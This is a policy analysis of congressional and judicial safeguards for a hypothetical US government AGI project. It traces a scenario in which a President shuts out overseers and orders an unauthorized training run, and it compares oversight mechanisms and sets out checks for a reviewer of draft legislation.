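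1. Congress appoints a body of seven members, and only Congress can dismiss them. Their appointment gives them access to every compartment in the project and every site it uses.
2. Once a month, three officials sign a certificate listing the project's training runs and any access it has refused. Copies go to the seven members, the intelligence committees and a panel of judges.
3. Every Friday, the body publishes yes-or-no answers with no technical content, including whether the project has refused it access.
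4. The project's money lapses every 180 days unless Congress votes for more.
5. A training run larger than the last one needs the consent of two institutions. An executive board judges the safety case, and the panel of judges checks that the evidence required by law is complete.
6. Four engineers from allied governments work in the data centre. They cannot stop a run, but they may tell their governments if the project sends them away.

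The seven members have no veto because, after *Bowsher*, Congress could not give them one.

### From day 0 to day 180

On day 0 the President tells his staff that a rival is weeks from building an equally capable model. He cuts the compartment to twelve people, bars the seven members and the allied engineers, and orders a larger training run without asking for anyone's consent. The run will take 100 days. He has timed this well, because Congress renewed the funding and the latest certificate arrived the day before.

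| Time | Duty broken | Who can see it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Access for the body; consent to the run | The members see only that guards have turned them away; the twelve and the operators know about the run | Any of the twelve, or an operator, by refusing the order |
| 72 hours | A court order to readmit the members | The members, the judges and any contractor named in the order | Contractors, by stopping work |
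| 7 days | Nothing new | The public, from the Friday notice; allied governments, from their engineers | Congress, by summoning officials; allies, by protesting or delaying supplies |
| 30 days | The monthly certificate | All three recipients | The judges, by presuming that an unauthorized run is under way |
| 60 days | The second certificate | The recipients, and the public from the notice | The Supreme Court, if it moves as fast as it did in *Youngstown*; two-thirds of both chambers, over a veto |
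| 180 days | The spending ban, if the project continues | Payment officers, contractors and Congress | Either chamber, by not renewing the money |

The most serious breach, starting a run without the judges' consent, is the hardest to detect. The seven members know at once that they are shut out, but not that a run has started. The judges know only that nobody has asked for their consent, which would also be true in a month with no run. If the President had let the members into the main site and started the run elsewhere, the first warning might have been the missing certificate on day 30. A better statute would let the judges presume an unauthorized run as soon as the project refused access, and order its contractors to stop.

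By day 60 the President's claim can be checked. He said the rival was weeks away, so it should have caught up by now. If it hasn't, his reason for the exception no longer holds, but the exception continues because the statute didn't tie it to his prediction. Congress could require a President who claims an emergency to name the date by which he expects the danger, and make the exception end on that date.

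The money lapses far too late to stop the run, which finishes on day 100 and leaves the President with the new model for 80 days before he needs a vote. If the crisis had begun at a random point in the funding period, there would have been a 56% chance (100 ÷ 180) that the money lapsed before the run ended, but a President can choose when to declare an emergency. A 60-day period would always end during the run, but it would require about six votes a year instead of two. Ordinary budget law also lets an agency keep paying for five years on contracts it signed before its money expired, so the statute would have to forbid spending on training after the lapse, even under existing contracts.

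The funding decision also depends heavily on which party controls Congress. A majority loyal to the President might renew the money without asking questions. The Democratic majorities elected in November might refuse it to a Republican President for reasons unrelated to AGI.

### If the emergency is real

Suppose the President is right, and the rival will have an equal model on day 21. The run he has ordered cannot prevent this, because it ends on day 100. If he had sent the safety case to the board and the judges together and given them a week, the run would have ended on day 107, 86 days after the rival caught up instead of 79. If the 290,000 chips in the earlier example had stood idle that week, and such chips last four years, the delay would have used up about $42 million of their $8.7 billion price.

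That is a small burden, but it assumes that both institutions approve the run. An honest board that applied Hastings-Woodhouse's safety standard might refuse for months, and in a real emergency that delay is the design's greatest drawback. The statute needs a lawful way to accept the risk. Congress could commit to voting, in closed session and within 72 hours, on whether to authorize a run that the board had refused. It can move that fast when it is frightened. Both chambers voted to authorize military force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Legislators might well make the wrong choice, but they would hear the board's objection first.

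The 180-day lapse could delay the project more than the review would, because a dispute in Congress has no time limit. Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, want "no-year" funding, which stays available until the project spends it. They argue that the project's budget must not be frozen whenever Congress fails to agree on a new one, though they accept that such funding takes some power away from Congress. Their concern is reasonable for guards, buildings and security research, which could have no-year funding while only the money for training lapses.

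"Weeks away" might also mean that the rival has stolen the weights, in which case a larger run could be the wrong response. Harris and Harris argue that without strong security, faster American progress helps China as much as the United States, or more, and they want the project to secure its work before it advances. If a spy is still inside the project, the new model may be stolen too. The project should find the leak first, and the board's week would give it time to start looking.

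### If it is a pretext

Now suppose the rival is not close to AGI, and the President wants a model that no board has examined. Every event in the table happens on the same day as before and looks the same from outside, so the design cannot depend on anyone knowing whether the emergency is real.

If the President has real evidence of an emergency, he could easily return to compliance by showing it to the judges and a few senior legislators in an afternoon and asking for a quick decision. If he has none, he has to keep refusing to comply. A long refusal therefore suggests that he has no evidence, but doesn't prove it, since an honest President might be protecting a spy in the rival's laboratory.

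Overseers can compare the claim with public estimates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, and 13 or 14 months behind if it could not learn from American advances. A secret project that released nothing would give Chinese developers less to learn from, so overseers told that those developers were weeks away would have reason to ask what had changed. The claim could still be true, because these estimates cannot account for a theft or a secret Chinese project.

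The President might also be sincere but mistaken. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious than it should have been. She also describes the panic in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model and commentators announced a "Sputnik moment", though later analysis suggested that existing trends could have predicted R1's performance. She would keep the office that tracks rivals separate from the teams building AGI, so that the builders cannot exaggerate a threat to justify going faster. In the illustration, that office should also send its estimates directly to the board and the judges.

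If the emergency is a pretext and the safeguards work, the country loses the same week and leaves the same chips idle, but it loses no ground to a rival that was about to catch up. If the safeguards fail, the President has a powerful model that nobody outside his circle has tested. Whether the review is worth having depends on how often such claims are false and how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose an unchecked run in a false emergency does ten times as much harm as a week's delay in a real one, and the review always prevents such a run. The review is then worth having if more than one emergency in eleven is false. Someone who thinks a week's delay could lose a war will choose a very different ratio, and no statute can settle that disagreement.

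### The case for speed and secrecy

In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of months could decide a military conflict. He expects AI to automate AI research and produce "a decade's leaps in a year", with the situation changing every week. He says managing that year would be "more like fighting a war" than spending years on careful evaluations and safety standards. He imagines officials considering a three-month delay to the next run after seeing warning signs in safety tests, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He would have the researchers work in a secure facility under extreme vetting and constant monitoring, because anyone who stole the weights would have the superintelligence itself.

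He also doubts that new institutions would help. He writes that the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them, whereas the courts, the Constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries.

Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, say that checks take time to develop and slow the work down, and that a project must keep its major decisions within a small group to prevent leaks. They also argue that speed is a safeguard, because a long lead gives researchers time to learn how to control the system. In their view, if the Chinese Communist Party won the race, Xi Jinping would control a superintelligence with no independent checks, so people who worry most about concentrated power should want the United States to stay ahead.

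This is a strong case for having a lead, but it does not justify what the President did on day 0. He gained seven days on a run that would finish long after the rival caught up. The argument is stronger if AI is already doing the research at ten times today's pace, because a week's delay would then lose as much progress as a 70-day delay does now. But the dangers of an unexamined model would also arrive sooner, and reviewers who had received the project's logs all along might answer in a day. Forethought is right to prefer safeguards that do not significantly reduce capability, since a democracy also has to survive foreign competition. Giving reviewers continuous access is one such safeguard, because they need less time to decide if they are already up to date.

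Keeping the project secret from China is also a poor reason to shut out the seven members. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that the project could not hide its energy use from adversaries, so China would know that it existed. The details still need protecting, but oversight would add only about a tenth to the number of people who could leak them. That assumes 300 researchers, in line with the core team of a few hundred that Aschenbrenner expects, plus the seven members, ten staff, five board members, three judges and four allied engineers.

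That calculation would change if AI replaced the researchers. One researcher told Harris and Harris that someday only a single executive might know about a company's most advanced work. If only twelve people ran the project, 29 overseers would more than triple the number with access, and officials would have a better argument for keeping the overseers out. But few employees would be left who could refuse an order, so Aschenbrenner's older checks would be weaker just when he relied on them most.

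Existing institutions also need to know what is happening. On day 0 a court has no case about the run and Congress has nothing to vote on, because neither has heard of it. Aschenbrenner partly concedes this in a footnote. He says the United States probably shouldn't repeat the Manhattan Project's concealment from Congress, and he suggests Senate confirmation for the AGI project's key officials. Confirmation would let senators question the twelve before they took office, but the President could still dismiss them.

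Harris and Harris go further than Aschenbrenner on oversight. They want checks built in "well before they're actually needed", constant direct contact between overseers and researchers, and the ability to halt development after a serious breach, a failure of control or a threat to oversight itself. They think credible democratic oversight would help the United States attract allies. They point out that some nuclear commanders can launch weapons without waiting for the President, subject to other checks. For an AGI project, they suggest deciding in advance which urgent decisions a few people may take.

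*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) uses the President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person. The usual defence of that authority is that enemy missiles could arrive within about half an hour. The decision to start a 100-day run has no comparable deadline.

### Five kinds of proposal against six effects

The table rates how well each kind of proposal handles the six effects an exception can have on an overseer. The ratings are for a project that Congress has named in a public statute, because most of the proposed mechanisms would never start operating on a project that nobody outside it knew about.

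| Proposal | Nobody tells it | Members not cleared | Posts or quorum lost | Someone overrules it | Decision comes first | Project ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure triggers | Holds: a missing report is a warning | Partly: they know a report exists but can't read it | Partly: other recipients still get copies | Fails: a report cannot block a step | Partly: an early trigger helps, but a monthly one may be late | Partly: recipients notice the silence |
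| Cleared members who may publish | Partly: they can publish a refusal, but not a run they don't know about | Partly: appointment clears them, but guards can keep them out | Holds if only Congress can dismiss them | Partly: they can tell the public that it happened | Fails: the warning follows the order | Partly: publicity adds pressure but stops nothing |
| Sunsets | Holds: the money ends even if nobody knows of the run | Partly: legislators can refuse renewal, but without the facts | Holds: a lapse needs nobody in post | Holds: only a new law can extend the power | Fails: a 100-day run ends before day 180 | Partly: officials would have to pay bills illegally |
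| Foreign inspection | Partly: inspectors can measure power use at known sites | Fails: the host issues the passes | Holds: their own governments employ them | Fails unless they hold a key | Partly: they may see a run start | Partly: their governments can protest or withhold supplies |
| Dispersed vetoes | Partly: a lock on the chips needs their signatures, but a paper rule doesn't | Partly: they can withhold consent but can't judge the evidence | Partly: an empty seat blocks consent, but the President can fill some seats | Partly: he can dismiss only the holders who work for him | Holds: the project must wait for a yes | Partly: locks slow down whoever controls the building |

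Nothing in the last column holds fully, because a law depends on people to carry it out. If the President ignores the statute, somebody has to refuse to operate the chips, deliver the parts or pay the bill. The voting odds calculated earlier apply here too, so a dozen people who fear the same dismissal provide little more protection than one.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer should begin by listing every waiver in the draft. Some are easy to find because they begin with "unless" or "except". Others are in phrases such as "to the extent practicable", "consistent with national security" or "as determined by the Secretary", and in definitions that leave out part of the project. For each waiver, the reviewer should write down who can invoke it, what that person must sign, who is told and when it ends. If the draft doesn't answer all of these, the waiver is unfinished. The reviewer should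 also check other laws, since a right of access in the draft is worth little if an older statute lets an official suspend it.

The reviewer should next check which officials the draft assumes will cooperate. Somebody has to open the gate, sign the certificate, send the logs, run the website, pay the contractors and carry out a court order. The reviewer should name the person who does each job, cross out everyone the President can dismiss, and see what still works. In the illustration, this removes the guards, the people who sign the certificate, the executive board, the payment officers and the marshals. The seven members, the judges, the allied governments and the people who run Congress's website remain, along with any contractor that would rather obey a court than the project's director. Those who remain can still tell the public about the refusal, but only the contractors can stop the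 run.

The incident reporting system the President's Super Intelligence Force is considering would fail this check for a government project. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Clayton wants a process for companies and federal agencies to identify harms quickly, and the Force is considering making reports mandatory. This could work well for private companies, but Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the Force sends its own findings to the President and his chief of staff. The President could therefore decide who heard about an incident in his own project.

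The last check compares every deadline with the work it is meant to control. The reviewer should add up the longest time it could take to notice a breach, decide what to do and enforce the decision, then compare the total with the time until the step becomes irreversible. In the illustration, a hidden run could go unnoticed for 30 days, and the judges might need three more to decide. Their order would arrive on day 33 of 100, which leaves time for a contractor to obey it. If more chips or better algorithms cut the run to 30 days, the same order would arrive after the run had finished. It would be safer to set the certificate's interval at a tenth of the shortest run the project could do, and recalculate it whenever the project buys chips.

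Deadlines also need rehearsing. The State Department holds regular drills for CRITIC, the government's urgent warning system, and aims to deliver each message in under ten minutes. An AGI project could hold a similar drill every few months, without telling staff the date. Someone playing the President would bar the members and order a run, and the reviewer would time how long a judge, a legislator and an allied government took to find out.
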